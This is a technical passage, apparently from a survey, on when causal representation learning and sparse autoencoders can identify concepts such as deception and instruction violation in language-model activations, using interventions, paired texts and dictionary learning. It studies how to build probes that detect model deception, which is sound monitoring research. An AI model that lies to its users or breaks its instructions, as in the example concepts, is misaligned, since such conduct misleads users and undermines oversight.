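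Collecting more data of this kind would not help, because a model with two independent latent variables, z₁ and z₂ − z₁, fits all three datasets perfectly. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample of the same form. Extending nonlinear ICA to dependent concepts does not resolve the ambiguity either, because the soft intervention changes the off-diagonal entries of the concepts' inverse covariance from −1 to −4.

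A perfect intervention on deception does separate it from violation. If we draw z₂ independently of z₁, with variance 1, the expression becomes z₁² + z₂². We already know z₁ from the intervention on violation, and in the new dataset the only linear functions uncorrelated with z₁ are multiples of z₂.

This last step requires a perfect intervention. Suppose the intervention only weakened the influence of violation, so that z₂ = 0.5z₁ + ε₂. The functions uncorrelated with z₁ would then be multiples of z₂ − 0.5z₁. Someone who believed the intervention was perfect would mistake this combination for deception, and their model would still fit every dataset.

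### One perfect intervention for each concept

Squires and colleagues prove the general result for linear mixing and linear causal relationships. Data without interventions, together with data from one perfect intervention on each concept, identify the concepts up to order and scale, and also the causal graph. The learner doesn't need to know which concept each intervention targets. If the interventions are soft, but change more than the noise variance, the data identify only which concepts directly or indirectly cause which others.

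In the worst case, leaving out even one concept makes the problem unidentifiable. If we intervene only on violation in the example, z₂ − z₁ fits as well as z₂ does. Surprisingly, a perfect intervention on deception alone isn't enough either. Consider the blends

w₁ = (2z₂ − z₁)/√5 and w₂ = (2z₁ + z₂)/√5.

The variables w₁ and w₂ have exactly the same covariances as z₁ and z₂, both in the original data and after the intervention that makes z₂ independent with variance 1. A model in which w₁ causes w₂ and the experimenter intervened on w₂ therefore fits both datasets. With this approach, isolating deception also requires intervening on its cause.

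Squires and colleagues turned their proof into an algorithm and tested it on 500 random models with five latent and ten observed variables. Its errors fell steadily as the sample size rose from 2,500 to 250,000. When they took the model's parameters from gene-expression data, where the effects were smaller, they used between 1 million and 100 million samples. All the samples came from models that satisfied the linear assumptions, so real activations could well require more samples.

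### Fixing a concept at one value

An intervention can also set a concept to a constant, which the concept modulation framework does not allow. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) handles this case by using the range of values the concepts can take, and assumes that the mixing function is a polynomial.

The first step shows that the learned variables are linear functions of the concepts. Suppose there is one concept z, and the true and learned mixing functions both have degree 2. If they agree on every observation, the learned variable ẑ and its square ẑ² must both be polynomials in z of degree at most 2. But if ẑ had degree 2, ẑ² would have degree 4. So ẑ is a linear function of z, plus a constant.

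The second step uses a dataset in which deception is constant and requires one learned variable to be constant there too. The first step showed that this variable is a weighted sum of all the concepts, plus a constant. The other concepts still vary freely, so their weights must be zero, and the variable is deception up to shift and scale. This argument works for a single concept, without interventions on its causes or assumptions about how the concepts are distributed or influence one another. Selecting existing texts with the same degree of deception works as well as creating new ones.

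When the mixing is linear, this suggests simply looking for the direction along which activations vary in general but not among equally honest texts. But everything else must vary freely among those texts, which is a demanding requirement. If all the honest texts also obey their instructions, instruction violation is constant too, and activations will not vary along any direction that blends violation and deception.

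When the mixing function is a nonlinear polynomial, the theorem also requires at least as many observed dimensions as a polynomial of that degree can have terms. With 100 concepts, that is 5,151 dimensions for degree 2 and 176,851 for degree 3, far more than the width of GPT-2's activations. The number can be much smaller if most of the terms are absent. For mixing functions that are not polynomials, Ahuja and colleagues prove approximate recovery, but only with many datasets, each with the concept fixed at a different value.

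The same approach can also identify concepts without interventions. Suppose each concept has a limited range and every combination of values within those ranges can occur. The possible values then fill a box, and the only linear maps that turn one box into another are reorderings and rescalings. With polynomial mixing, this identifies each concept even if the concepts are correlated. The need for every combination is another reason to collect obedient lies and disobedient truths, including the extreme cases.

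### Interventions with nonlinear mixing

Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, allow any smooth, invertible mixing function but assume that the concepts are Gaussian with linear causal relationships. As in time-contrastive learning, the Jacobian cancels when we subtract the log densities of two datasets. If the intervention doesn't change the means, this leaves

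log pₑ(x) − log p₀(x) = −½ zᵀ(Θₑ − Θ₀)z + constant,

where Θₑ and Θ₀ are the concepts' inverse covariances with and without the intervention. In the example, the first term on the right is −1.5z₁² for the intervention on violation and −1.5(z₂ − z₁)² for the soft intervention on deception.

One intervention on each concept, soft or perfect, determines the concepts up to an invertible linear map. If all the interventions are perfect, they determine the concepts up to order and scale. Nonlinear mixing therefore requires no more interventions than linear mixing, as long as the concepts are Gaussian. That assumption is doubtful for deception, since many texts contain none.

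Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, drop the Gaussian and linear assumptions. They use a pair of perfect interventions on each concept. Suppose that two datasets both set deception at random, with densities q₁ and q₂. Every other mechanism is the same in both, so everything else cancels:

log p₁(x) − log p₂(x) = log q₁(z₂) − log q₂(z₂).

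The right side depends only on deception. If it always rises or always falls with z₂, the log-odds of an ideal classifier that distinguishes the two datasets recover deception up to a change of scale, which may be nonlinear. For example, if q₁ and q₂ are Gaussian with variance 1 and means 1 and −1, the log-odds are 2z₂. As with filtering, the log-odds leave out anything that differs between the datasets only because deception differs.

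Soft interventions do not have this property. If we instead shift the mean of the noise ε₂ to 1 in one dataset and to −1 in the other, the log-odds become 2(z₂ − z₁), so they depend on violation again.

Someone interested only in deception could use this equation with a single pair of datasets. Recovering all n concepts takes n pairs, and the learner must know which datasets belong together. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that for two concepts, one perfect intervention on each is enough if there is also a dataset without interventions, except when the mechanisms happen to match in an unusual way.

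In 50 simulated systems with two concepts, only the model with the correct graph and intervention targets recovered the concepts, and in most cases it also fitted held-out data best. Model fit can therefore help to choose between causal accounts, although even a further test used only three concepts.

### Interventions on several unknown concepts

Interventions on language are unlikely to affect only one concept. *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) allows each environment to change an unknown set of concepts, provided that the mixing is linear. The changes can be written as a matrix with a row for each concept and a column for each environment, with a 1 where the environment changes the concept and a 0 elsewhere. The rows must be linearly independent. An environment that changes only deception and another that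 changes both deception and violation satisfy this condition. If every environment that changes one also changes the other, the two rows are equal and the condition fails.

With perfect interventions and additive noise, the concepts are then identifiable up to order and scale. With soft interventions, they are identifiable only up to ancestors, which means each learned variable is a weighted sum of one concept and its direct and indirect causes. In the example, the learned variable for violation would be correct because violation has no causes in the model, but the one for deception could be a weighted sum of deception and violation. Both results also require the interventions to change more than the noise, as in the theorem for single interventions.

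Linear independence requires at least n environments for n concepts. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, show that a number proportional to log n can be enough when the causal relationships are also linear. Their interventions fix several concepts at constant values. As in the filtering theorem, for any two concepts, one environment must fix the first but not the second, and another the reverse.

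Thirteen environments can meet the condition for 1,000 concepts. There are 1,716 ways to choose six environments out of 13, so we can assign each concept a different set of six in which to fix it. No set contains another, so for any two concepts, each is fixed in at least one environment where the other is not. The theorem also requires two versions of the data without interventions, and each concept's noise variance must change by a different factor from one version to the other. In language, this requirement may be harder to meet than the one on interventions.

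Lee and colleagues also bound their estimator's error for finite samples. They know of only one earlier work with such bounds. It covers single-concept interventions, and its error is proportional to the sample size raised to the power −1/4, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data.

The table compares these theorems' requirements for recovering n concepts separately. Every theorem except the one by von Kügelgen and colleagues also requires a dataset without interventions.

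| Theorem | Mixing function | Concepts | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear causal relationships | n perfect |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Polynomial | Any relationships, with enough freedom to vary | n that each fix one concept |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Smooth and invertible | Linear and Gaussian | n perfect |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | Smooth and invertible | Any smooth densities | 2n perfect, in known pairs |
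| Varici and colleagues | Linear | Additive noise | At least n perfect, on unknown sets |
| Lee and colleagues | Linear | Linear causal relationships | About log n, each fixing an unknown set |

Jiang and Aragam (2023), in *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions*, recover only the causal graph, using at most one intervention per hidden variable and without assuming linearity. Their method could be used to show that violation causes deception, but it would not provide a probe for either concept.

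### What counts as an intervention on a language model

The theorems concern interventions on the concepts that generate the observations. For text, an experimenter could come close by writing a set of scenarios, tossing a coin for each one to decide whether the speaker lies, and then writing the rest of the text to follow naturally. The coin toss stops violation from influencing deception, but the consequences of lying can still appear. Two coins with different odds would provide a pair of perfect interventions. If one batch contains 80% lies and the other 20%, the ideal log-odds between the batches are 1.39 for every lie and −1.39 for every truth, whatever else is in the text. The formal theorem requires continuous concepts, but the other factors cancel in the same way. The text must make it possible to tell whether the speaker is lying.

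Editing a finished text differs from intervening on the concept because the rest of the text stays the same. For example, changing "I did not delete the file" to "I deleted the file" may turn a lie into the truth, but any effects of the lie remain in the rest of the conversation. Such edits produce before-and-after pairs, which need their own theorems.

An experimenter could study a model's own deception by changing its incentive to lie, for example by promising a reward for a clean record. This controls only the incentive, and the model is probably still more likely to lie when it has broken a rule. The reward is therefore at best a soft intervention on deception, and the representation found for deception may still be mixed with violation. The reward might also change how often the model breaks rules, which would make it an intervention on both concepts. Describing the reward in the prompt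 can also change the activations directly, contrary to the assumption of shared mixing. Ordering the model to lie gives more control over deception, but it makes lying the obedient choice and so also changes violation.

Editing activations intervenes at a later stage, so adding a vector to an activation changes the model's subsequent computation but not the concepts in the input text. It also bypasses the mixing function that the theorems assume is shared. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) points out that neural networks are unusual because it is clear what an intervention on a neuron is. It isn't as clear what an intervention on a concept is. To know which vector changes only deception, we would already need the direction we are looking for, so activation edits are better for testing a direction than for identifying it.

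Training is the most ambiguous kind of intervention. Jørgensen and colleagues note that developers might try to make a model more honest through reinforcement learning from human feedback, constitutional AI (training a model to follow written principles) or other methods, and that there is no agreement on whether these are the same intervention. Training also changes the network's weights, and therefore how concepts map to activations.

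### Identified concepts that fail to predict

Even if a theorem's assumptions hold in every observed environment, the identified model may fail to predict the effects of new actions. Jørgensen and colleagues show this with two Gaussian concepts, A and B, where A causes B. We can think of A as violation and B as deception. At first both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The learner sees these data and two further environments, all with the same linear mixing:

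- Action 1 raises the mean of A to 1, which raises the mean of B to 0.5.
- Action 2 sets B at random with mean 1 and variance 1, independently of A.

Both are perfect interventions, so the theorem by Squires and colleagues applies and identifies A and B up to order and scale. A third action raises the means of both A and B to 1 and leaves their variances and correlation unchanged. It affects A exactly as action 1 does. If we treat it as the same intervention on A, the model predicts a mean of 0.5 for B, but the actual mean is 1.

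The probes still work in this example as long as the third action doesn't change the mixing function, because the recovered weights still give the correct values of A and B for every text. The model fails only at predicting how a change in violation will affect deception. This failure matters more for preventing deception than for detecting it.

The third action was not an intervention on A alone, because it also changed B's mechanism, but the learner needs some way to know this in advance. If we reject an action as a valid test whenever the result contradicts the model, no experiment can refute the model. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under such a rule, every causal model that fits the data collected without interventions counts as valid. They conclude that researchers have to specify which real actions correspond to which interventions. If every available action changes only one concept's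 mechanism, a model identified up to order and scale also predicts the effects correctly under the rule used in the example.

The concept may also be too coarse. Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of total cholesterol, which is the sum of LDL and HDL. In their simplified model, a heart disease score rises by an average of 0.5 per unit of total cholesterol in data without interventions. But raising the total by one unit through LDL increases the score by 2, while raising it through HDL lowers the score by 1. A single variable for deception could have the same problem if it combines false statements with omissions, because two prompts that raise it equally might have different effects on what the user believes.

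## Using pairs of texts in which few concepts change

Editing a text produces a before-and-after pair in which most concepts stay the same. If an edit turns a lie into a truth and leaves the topic and tone alone, the difference between the two activations can reflect only the concepts that changed. Even if we don't know which concepts those are, we can take many pairs with different changes and look for the representation in which the fewest variables change per pair. This sparsity can replace concept labels because a variable that blends two concepts usually changes whenever either of them does, so blending tends to increase the count.

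### Perturbing a few latent variables at a time

Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2022), in *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations*, start with an observation x that has latent variables z, and add several altered copies. Copy k has latent variables z + δₖ, where δₖ is unknown but the same for every observation. The learner trains an encoder g and guesses the perturbations so that

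g(x̃ₖ) = g(x) + δ̂ₖ

for every observation and every copy. If the perturbations span the latent space and the functions are smooth enough, g(x) must be a linear function of z, plus a constant. Roughly speaking, a curved function would respond to the same perturbation by different amounts at different values of z.

This linear function could still blend the variables. But if each perturbation changes only one latent variable, and the learner allows each guess to change only one learned variable, the function can only reorder and rescale the variables, because it must send each axis to another axis. The latent variables can have any continuous distribution in which all combinations of values are possible, so deception and violation may be correlated. Ahuja and colleagues explain that Locatello and colleagues used the same kind of perturbation in 2020 but assumed independent variables. Brehmer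 and colleagues proved a related result in 2022 for data generated by causal interventions.

If each perturbation changes a block of variables, the theorem separates the blocks but not the variables within them. As with the intersections of blocks described earlier, a concept can still be isolated if it is the only one that two blocks share. Suppose each edit in one set changes either deception and violation, or topic and tone. Each edit in a second set changes either deception and topic, or violation and tone. The theorem then identifies deception up to scale and shift. The learner must know which edits affect the same block, and the edits to each block must change its concepts in different proportions.

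In simulations with 20 latent variables, the recovered variables had an average correlation of 0.99 with the true ones when every observation came with all 20 single-variable perturbations. The correlation fell to between 0.82 and 0.88 when each observation came with only one of these perturbations. Text is a further problem because an edit would have to change deception by the same amount in every text.

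### Sparse mechanisms and sparse mixing

Sparsity can also apply to what causes the latent variables to change. In their work on mechanism sparsity, Lachapelle and colleagues assume that each action or earlier latent variable affects only a few of the current ones, and they search for a model with few such connections. For example, a persona might directly affect deception and confidence but not violation. Their theorem still requires an observed auxiliary variable or a time series, a particular family of distributions, and a suitable pattern of connections.

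Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, instead assume that the mixing function is sparse. For each latent variable, there must be a set of observed variables that have only that latent variable in common. For example, if one observed variable depends on deception and violation and another on deception and topic, only deception affects both. The learner chooses the mixing function with the fewest connections. Under some further conditions, this recovers independent latent variables up to their order and an invertible transformation of each, without any auxiliary variable. In the linear case, it even works for Gaussian variables, because rotating a sparse mixing matrix makes it denser.

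The assumption that each coordinate depends on only a few concepts is hard to justify for activations, because next-token training determines them at best up to an invertible linear map, which can turn a sparse mixture into a dense one. The number of concepts that change between two texts, however, does not depend on the coordinates.

### Sparse shift autoencoders

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, apply this idea to language models. They assume that an activation is h = Ac, where c contains all the concepts in a text. If the concepts change by δ between two texts, the activations change by

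Δh = Aδ.

Concepts that stay the same within every pair cancel out, so there can be more concepts in total than activation dimensions. From here on, A and δ refer only to the concepts that change in at least one pair.

A sparse shift autoencoder has a linear encoder R, which turns Δh into estimated concept changes δ̂, and a linear decoder Q, which reconstructs Δh from them. Both also have constant terms. Training minimises the reconstruction error, subject to a limit on the average number of nonzero entries in δ̂. Each row of R gives the weights of a probe, and each column of Q is a steering vector.

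The identifiability theorem makes four assumptions:

- **Linear representation.** The activation is a linear function of the concepts.
- **Independent directions.** No changing concept has a direction that is a combination of the others' directions. There can therefore be at most as many changing concepts as activation dimensions.
- **Spanning changes.** The observed changes δ point in enough directions to span the space of changing concepts.
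- **Diverse changes.** For each concept, the pairs in which it stays the same must together change every other concept. This is the support-variability condition. Also, when a given set of concepts changes, the sizes of the changes must have a joint density, so that they almost never satisfy an exact linear relation such as being equal.

The first three assumptions give linear identifiability, meaning that δ̂ = L⁻¹δ and Q = AL for some invertible matrix L. If the fourth also holds and the limit equals the true average number of changed concepts, L can only reorder and rescale the concepts. The texts in a pair can still differ in many concepts. With ten concepts, the support-variability condition can hold even if nine change in every pair, as long as each concept is sometimes the one that stays the same.

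In practice nobody knows the true average, so Joshi and colleagues choose the limit that makes separate training runs agree best. The theorem covers only a limit on the number of nonzero entries in δ̂, but they limit the sum of the entries' absolute values instead because the count is not differentiable.

### Why blending increases the number of changes

Suppose only deception changes in 30% of pairs, only violation changes in 30%, and both change in 40%. Each concept changes in 70% of pairs, so the average number of changes per pair is 1.4. If the learned variables are d + v and v, the first changes in every pair and the second in 70%, so the average is 1.7. This exceeds the limit, so the theorem rules out the blend.

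The general proof, which Joshi and colleagues take from earlier work by Lachapelle and colleagues, goes as follows:

1. Because L is invertible, we can match each learned variable with a different true concept that it contains.
2. A learned variable changes whenever any concept in it changes, because the joint density rules out exact cancellation. It therefore changes at least as often as its matched concept.
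3. The total can stay within the limit only if no learned variable changes while its matched concept stays the same.
4. A learned variable matched with deception therefore cannot contain any concept that sometimes changes while deception stays the same. If this covers all the other concepts, the variable contains only deception.

Because step 4 applies to each concept separately, it shows what data a particular purpose requires. A probe for deception requires pairs that change each of the other concepts while deception stays the same, whereas a steering vector requires pairs that change deception while each of the other concepts stays the same. No single pair has to hold all the other concepts fixed.

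### When deception never changes alone

Suppose every system prompt tells the model to be honest. Making a text more deceptive then also makes it violate its instructions more, but a text can violate other instructions without deceiving anyone. Suppose also that only violation changes in 60% of pairs, and that both violation and deception change in the other 40%, by amounts that vary independently. The average number of concepts that change per pair is then 1 + 0.4 = 1.4.

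As in the first example, let deception add (1, 0) to the activation and violation add (0, 2), so that A = [[1, 0], [0, 2]]. Consider the learned variables

d̂ = d and v̂ = v − d.

The variable v̂ changes in every pair, just as v does, and d̂ changes in 40%. The average is again 1.4, so the limit allows this solution. In matrix form,

L⁻¹ = [[1, 0], [−1, 1]] and L = [[1, 0], [1, 1]].

The encoder and decoder are therefore

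R = L⁻¹A⁻¹ = [[1, 0], [−1, 0.5]] and Q = AL = [[1, 0], [2, 2]].

The first row of R, (1, 0), measures deception exactly. But the steering vector for deception, the first column of Q, is (1, 2), and adding it raises violation as much as deception. The steering vector for violation is correct, but its probe measures v − d instead of v.

The −1 in L⁻¹ could be any other number, so the solutions form a family of triangular matrices. The top right entry must be zero, because if d̂ contained any violation, it would change in every pair and the average would rise to 2.

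Limiting the sum of absolute values instead of the count can make the wrong steering vector more likely. Joshi and colleagues rescale each column of the decoder to length one, so the encoder can't meet the limit by shrinking its outputs. For a pair in which both concepts rise by 1, the absolute values then add up to 3 with the true directions, but only √5, or about 2.2, with the blended vector.

If deception sometimes changed alone but violation never did, the steering vector for deception would be correct, but the probe for deception could contain violation. If the two always changed together, any two independent blends of them would also change in every pair. The average would then be 2 for every invertible L, so the method would recover neither concept.

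### Yes-or-no concepts and random pairs

The requirement of a joint density is easy to overlook, but it matters for concepts that are either present or absent. Return to the data in which half of all texts are deceptive, and violation occurs in 90% of deceptive texts and 10% of honest ones. If we pair these texts at random, we get:

| What changes | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Neither concept | 41% |
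| Both, in the same direction | 40.5% |
| Both, in opposite directions | 0.5% |
| Deception only | 9% |
| Violation only | 9% |

The support-variability condition holds because each concept sometimes changes alone. Each of the two concepts changes in half of the pairs, so the true representation averages 1 change per pair. Replacing violation with d − v gives a blended representation. The variable d − v stays the same whenever both concepts change in the same direction, so it changes in only 18.5% of pairs. The blended representation therefore averages 0.5 + 0.185 = 0.685 changes per pair, which makes it sparser than the true one. A limit of 1 on this average allows both representations, but any lower limit excludes the true one.

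The new variable is nonzero only for obedient lies and disobedient truths, and the steering vector for deception becomes (1, 2). The VAEs trained on correlated images learned something similar, with one variable for the joint trend and another for the exceptions. The true representation is sparser than such a blend only if the pairs are deliberately chosen so that each concept changes alone more often than both change in the same direction.

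Joshi and colleagues suggest that in practice one can pair any two texts at random. This would not work here. Treating the concepts as matters of degree would not help, because two random texts would then differ at least slightly in almost every concept, and almost none would stay the same while others changed. More concepts could also change than there are activation dimensions. Controlled edits or matched scenarios fit the theorem better.

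### What the reported scores measure

The usual score for these methods is the mean correlation coefficient, which is the average absolute correlation between each learned variable and the one reference variable matched to it. A score of 1 means perfect recovery up to order and scale, but only if the reference variables are the true ones.

In a test on synthetic data with ten concepts, of which up to seven changed in each pair, the sparse shift autoencoder scored 0.993, compared with 0.769 for the same kind of model without the sparsity constraint. The data satisfied the theorem's assumptions by design.

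With language models, an encoder can be compared with one from another training run. For encoders with exactly as many dimensions as changing concepts, Joshi and colleagues report scores of about 0.99 on four datasets of word pairs, including one with correlated concepts, and 0.93 on TruthfulQA. These scores measure how closely the runs agree, not whether they recover the true concepts. For example, two runs on the random pairs above could agree perfectly on d and d − v.

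Agreement also depends on how many dimensions the encoder has. When it had more dimensions than there were changing concepts, scores fell to between 0.70 and 0.76 on the word pairs and to 0.69 on TruthfulQA. On a dataset with 135 concepts, scores dropped sharply as the encoder grew without the sparsity constraint, but remained fairly stable with it. Someone looking for deception in ordinary text would not know how many dimensions to use.

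Joshi and colleagues also report correlations with concept labels. The table gives some of the results for Gemma-2-2B. GemmaScope is a published set of ordinary SAEs.

| Dataset | Sparse shift autoencoder | GemmaScope | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated pairs | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

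The large advantage on correlated pairs is less relevant to deception than it sounds. Those pairs translate words between English and either French or German, and each pair is designed to involve only one of these two changes. Deception and violation are harder to separate because they often change together. On sycophancy and refusal, which are closer to deception, a probe trained with labels did much better. But we can't tell from labels for one concept whether a learned variable also contains a correlate.

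Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They generated sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and domain, and controlled how often a given sentiment occurred with a given domain. Supervised probes scored highest until the correlation reached about 0.9, although their scores started to fall above 0.5. Sparse shift autoencoders were among the best unsupervised methods, and their scores stayed about the same even at a correlation of 1.

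Mueller and colleagues say the theory predicts this stable score. It does so only if the concepts still change separately in some pairs, because otherwise the support-variability condition fails. The score may have stayed stable partly because the other values of sentiment and domain could still vary. The result is encouraging for strong but imperfect correlations, at least for simple concepts in generated sentences.

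### Concepts that change a model's behaviour

Changing some concepts alters what a model does. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues use this to find pairs without editing any texts. They sort inputs into classes by the model's behaviour, such as a high, medium or low probability of refusing. A concept is a causal differentiating concept for two classes if changing it can move some inputs from one class to the other, while changing any other single concept cannot.

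The method assumes that every concept of interest plays this role for some pair of classes. It also assumes that the log-odds between classes are linear in the concepts. It then trains a small layer on top of the model's final activations with two objectives:

1. The layer's outputs must predict the behaviour class through a softmax. This aims to identify the concepts up to a linear map and a shift.
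2. For each pair of classes, the learner guesses a change in a single output. It then searches for an input from each class whose outputs differ by that amount, and trains the layer to make the closest match closer. Together, the guesses must cover all the outputs.

Goyal and colleagues state that these objectives identify the concepts up to order and scale. Their proof adapts the result on sparse perturbations. In that result the same perturbation applies to every observation, but here only some inputs have to match. If the classes cover broad regions, a slightly rotated representation may also contain matching inputs, so the guarantee seems to need a further condition, such as that the inputs form compact groups.

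For the main test, they used real biographies and simulated a model that judges whether a person earns a six-figure salary. The simulated answer depended on gender only for medium-income occupations, which gave four behaviour classes. The aim was to recover gender and occupation level from the activations of three language models:

| Language model | Correlation, prediction only | Correlation, full method | Disentanglement, prediction only | Disentanglement, full method |
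|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.32 | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.91 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.06 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.86 |

The disentanglement score is 1 when each learned variable helps predict only one concept. For comparison, the experimenters used the true labels to pick the best two features from published SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. Even in the best layer, these features scored only 0.76. The comparison favours the new method somewhat, because it trained on the behaviour classes and the SAEs did not. The experimenters also designed the simulated behaviour to satisfy the assumption about differentiating concepts.

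In a case study of real refusals by Llama-3.1-8B, the method arranged harmful, harmless and seemingly harmful prompts along two axes. Goyal and colleagues interpret these axes as harmfulness and topic, but they had no ground-truth concepts to compare them with.

To apply the method to deception, we would need a behaviour that responds to deception and violation separately. Suppose a model reviews transcripts and either approves them, asks for a correction or reports a breach. If deception alone can change an approval to a request for correction, and violation alone can change it to a report, these three classes of response contain information about both concepts. If the response depends only on d + v, we cannot use it to distinguish the two concepts.

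## What sparse autoencoders can and cannot recover

Pairs of texts take effort to build, and the theorem for sparse shift autoencoders applies only when the number of changing concepts is no greater than the number of activation dimensions. Ordinary SAEs train on activations from any text, without pairs or labels, and can represent far more concepts than there are dimensions, provided that only a few are active at once. Researchers have used them to build large catalogues of features, some labelled "deception".

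### More concepts than dimensions

An SAE models an activation h with N dimensions as

h ≈ Dz + b,

where D is a dictionary with K columns, called atoms, and b is a constant vector. The code z has K entries, of which at most k are nonzero. Each atom and its entry in the code make up one feature. K is larger than N, while k is much smaller. For example, Nelson and colleagues, in their work on identifiable SAEs, used 4,096 atoms for activations with 768 dimensions and allowed 40 to be active at a time.

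Traditional dictionary learning solves an optimisation problem to find each code. An SAE instead trains an encoder, usually a matrix followed by a simple nonlinear step, that computes the code in one pass. Training reduces the reconstruction error and keeps the code sparse, either by penalising the sum of its entries (L1) or by keeping only the k largest (TopK).

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) assume that concepts add up linearly in a network's activations. Zhou and Klindt's capacity result gives a reason to doubt this when the activations have too few dimensions for the concepts that matter to prediction, which is the case SAEs are meant for. The activations are then generically nonlinear functions of those concepts.

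### When a sparse code is unique

Suppose first that we know the dictionary. With more atoms than dimensions, infinitely many codes reconstruct the same activation, so we need sparsity to single one out. If two k-sparse codes z and z′ both give h, then D(z − z′) = 0. z − z′ can have up to 2k nonzero entries, k from each code, so the conditions for k-sparse codes concern combinations of 2k atoms.

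The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent:

spark(D) = min{‖u‖₀ : Du = 0, u ≠ 0},

where ‖u‖₀ counts the nonzero entries of u. Every k-sparse code is unique exactly when spark(D) > 2k.

Suppose a dictionary contains the directions from the first example, (1, 0) for deception and (0, 2) for violation, plus a third atom, (1, 2), for the two together. Any two of these atoms are linearly independent but all three are dependent, so the spark is 3. Codes with one active atom are unique because 3 > 2, but uniqueness fails when two atoms can be active, since (1, 2) could be deception plus violation or the third atom alone. A method that selects the code with fewer active atoms will return the third atom.

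Real SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly, so atoms that are nearly dependent also cause trouble. The restricted isometry property (RIP) requires

(1 − δ)‖u‖² ≤ ‖Du‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖u‖²

for some δ below 1 and every u with at most 2k nonzero entries. For atoms of length one, a small δ means that any 2k of them are close to perpendicular. The left inequality guarantees that the spark exceeds 2k. It also limits the effect of errors: if two k-sparse codes both reconstruct h to within ε, they differ by at most 2ε/√(1 − δ). With one active atom at a time and two atoms whose cosine similarity is 0.9, δ is 0.9 and the codes can differ by up to 6.3ε.

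Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, proved uniqueness for dictionaries in which each atom uses only a few activation coordinates and any 2k atoms together use enough different coordinates. But checking such a condition, or the RIP, for a given dictionary is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently for large dictionaries. Mendoza-Smith therefore uses the theorem to motivate the design and does not certify that the SAEs in the experiments meet the condition.

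### Learning the dictionary too

Spark and the RIP describe the angles between atoms, not how often concepts occur together. Co-occurrence starts to matter when the dictionary is unknown.

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) proved the first recovery guarantee for an SAE training algorithm. The proof assumes that each activation is a sparse sum of true feature directions with nonnegative coefficients, and that these directions are incoherent (close to perpendicular). The algorithm adjusts each encoder neuron's bias during training to control how often the neuron fires, and it recovers all the features when the assumptions hold. A practical version, which sets different firing rates for different groups of neurons, learned more consistent features than the standard methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B. This result is encouraging, but it can't confirm that real activations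 satisfy the assumptions.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, reached a more pessimistic result for SAEs that minimise reconstruction error alone, which can get the true features wrong even when they are optimal. They derive an optimal SAE for certain arrangements of the feature directions, assuming that the features are independent and that each is zero with probability S.

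In one of their examples, with concept names added, topic has the direction (1, 0), deception (0, 1) and violation (0, −1). A text with values of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 for these concepts has the activation (0.5, 0.2). The SAE assigns 0.5 to topic, 0.2 to deception and 0 to violation, which reconstructs the activation perfectly. Topic is therefore the strongest feature, even though deception is the strongest concept in the text. This happens because the spark is only 2. The atoms for deception and violation are linearly dependent, so the activation reveals only the difference between their values.

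Cui and colleagues prove that, as the sparsity S approaches 1, the optimal SAE is unique and fully recovers the features. In that limit, almost every activation that contains any feature contains only one, so cases such as a text that is both deceptive and disobedient become negligible.

The theorem by Nelson and colleagues permits many active atoms and some dependence between them, but it guarantees only run-to-run stability. Two SAEs must satisfy four conditions:

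- **Low error.** Both reconstruct nearly every activation to within ε.
- **Approximate RIP.** The RIP holds for the union of any two sets of atoms that are active in actual codes. This is weaker than the full RIP, which covers every possible combination, and an experimenter can estimate it from samples.
- **Diverse co-occurrence.** No atom appears in only one combination, and no two atoms always appear together.
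- **Varying sizes.** For each set of active atoms, the sizes of the entries vary in every direction, at least over some region. (An earlier version of this condition turned out to be too weak when Nelson and colleagues formalised the proof for a computer to check.)

The two dictionaries and their codes then agree approximately, up to order and sign, and the disagreement vanishes as ε approaches zero.

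The condition on co-occurrence resembles the advice to collect obedient lies and disobedient truths, but it applies to the SAE's own atoms. If deception and violation always occur together in the training text, a single atom for both can satisfy the condition, and every run could recover the same combined atom. The guarantee also covers only the training distribution, so it doesn't apply if the correlation later reverses.

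### A stable dictionary with unstable codes

Even if every run learns the same dictionary, their encoders can use it differently. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, for any encoder there is another that reconstructs the activations equally well but activates different atoms for some inputs.

Their construction puts four atoms in one plane. Two are (1, 0) for deception and (0, 1) for violation, and the other two are the blends (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), scaled to length one. A text with both concepts has the activation (1, 1). One encoder can give the deception and violation atoms a value of 1 each, while another gives each blend a value of about 0.75. Both codes use two atoms and reconstruct the activation perfectly. The dictionary's spark is 3, and guaranteeing unique two-sparse codes requires at least 5, so the dictionary doesn't determine which encoder is right.

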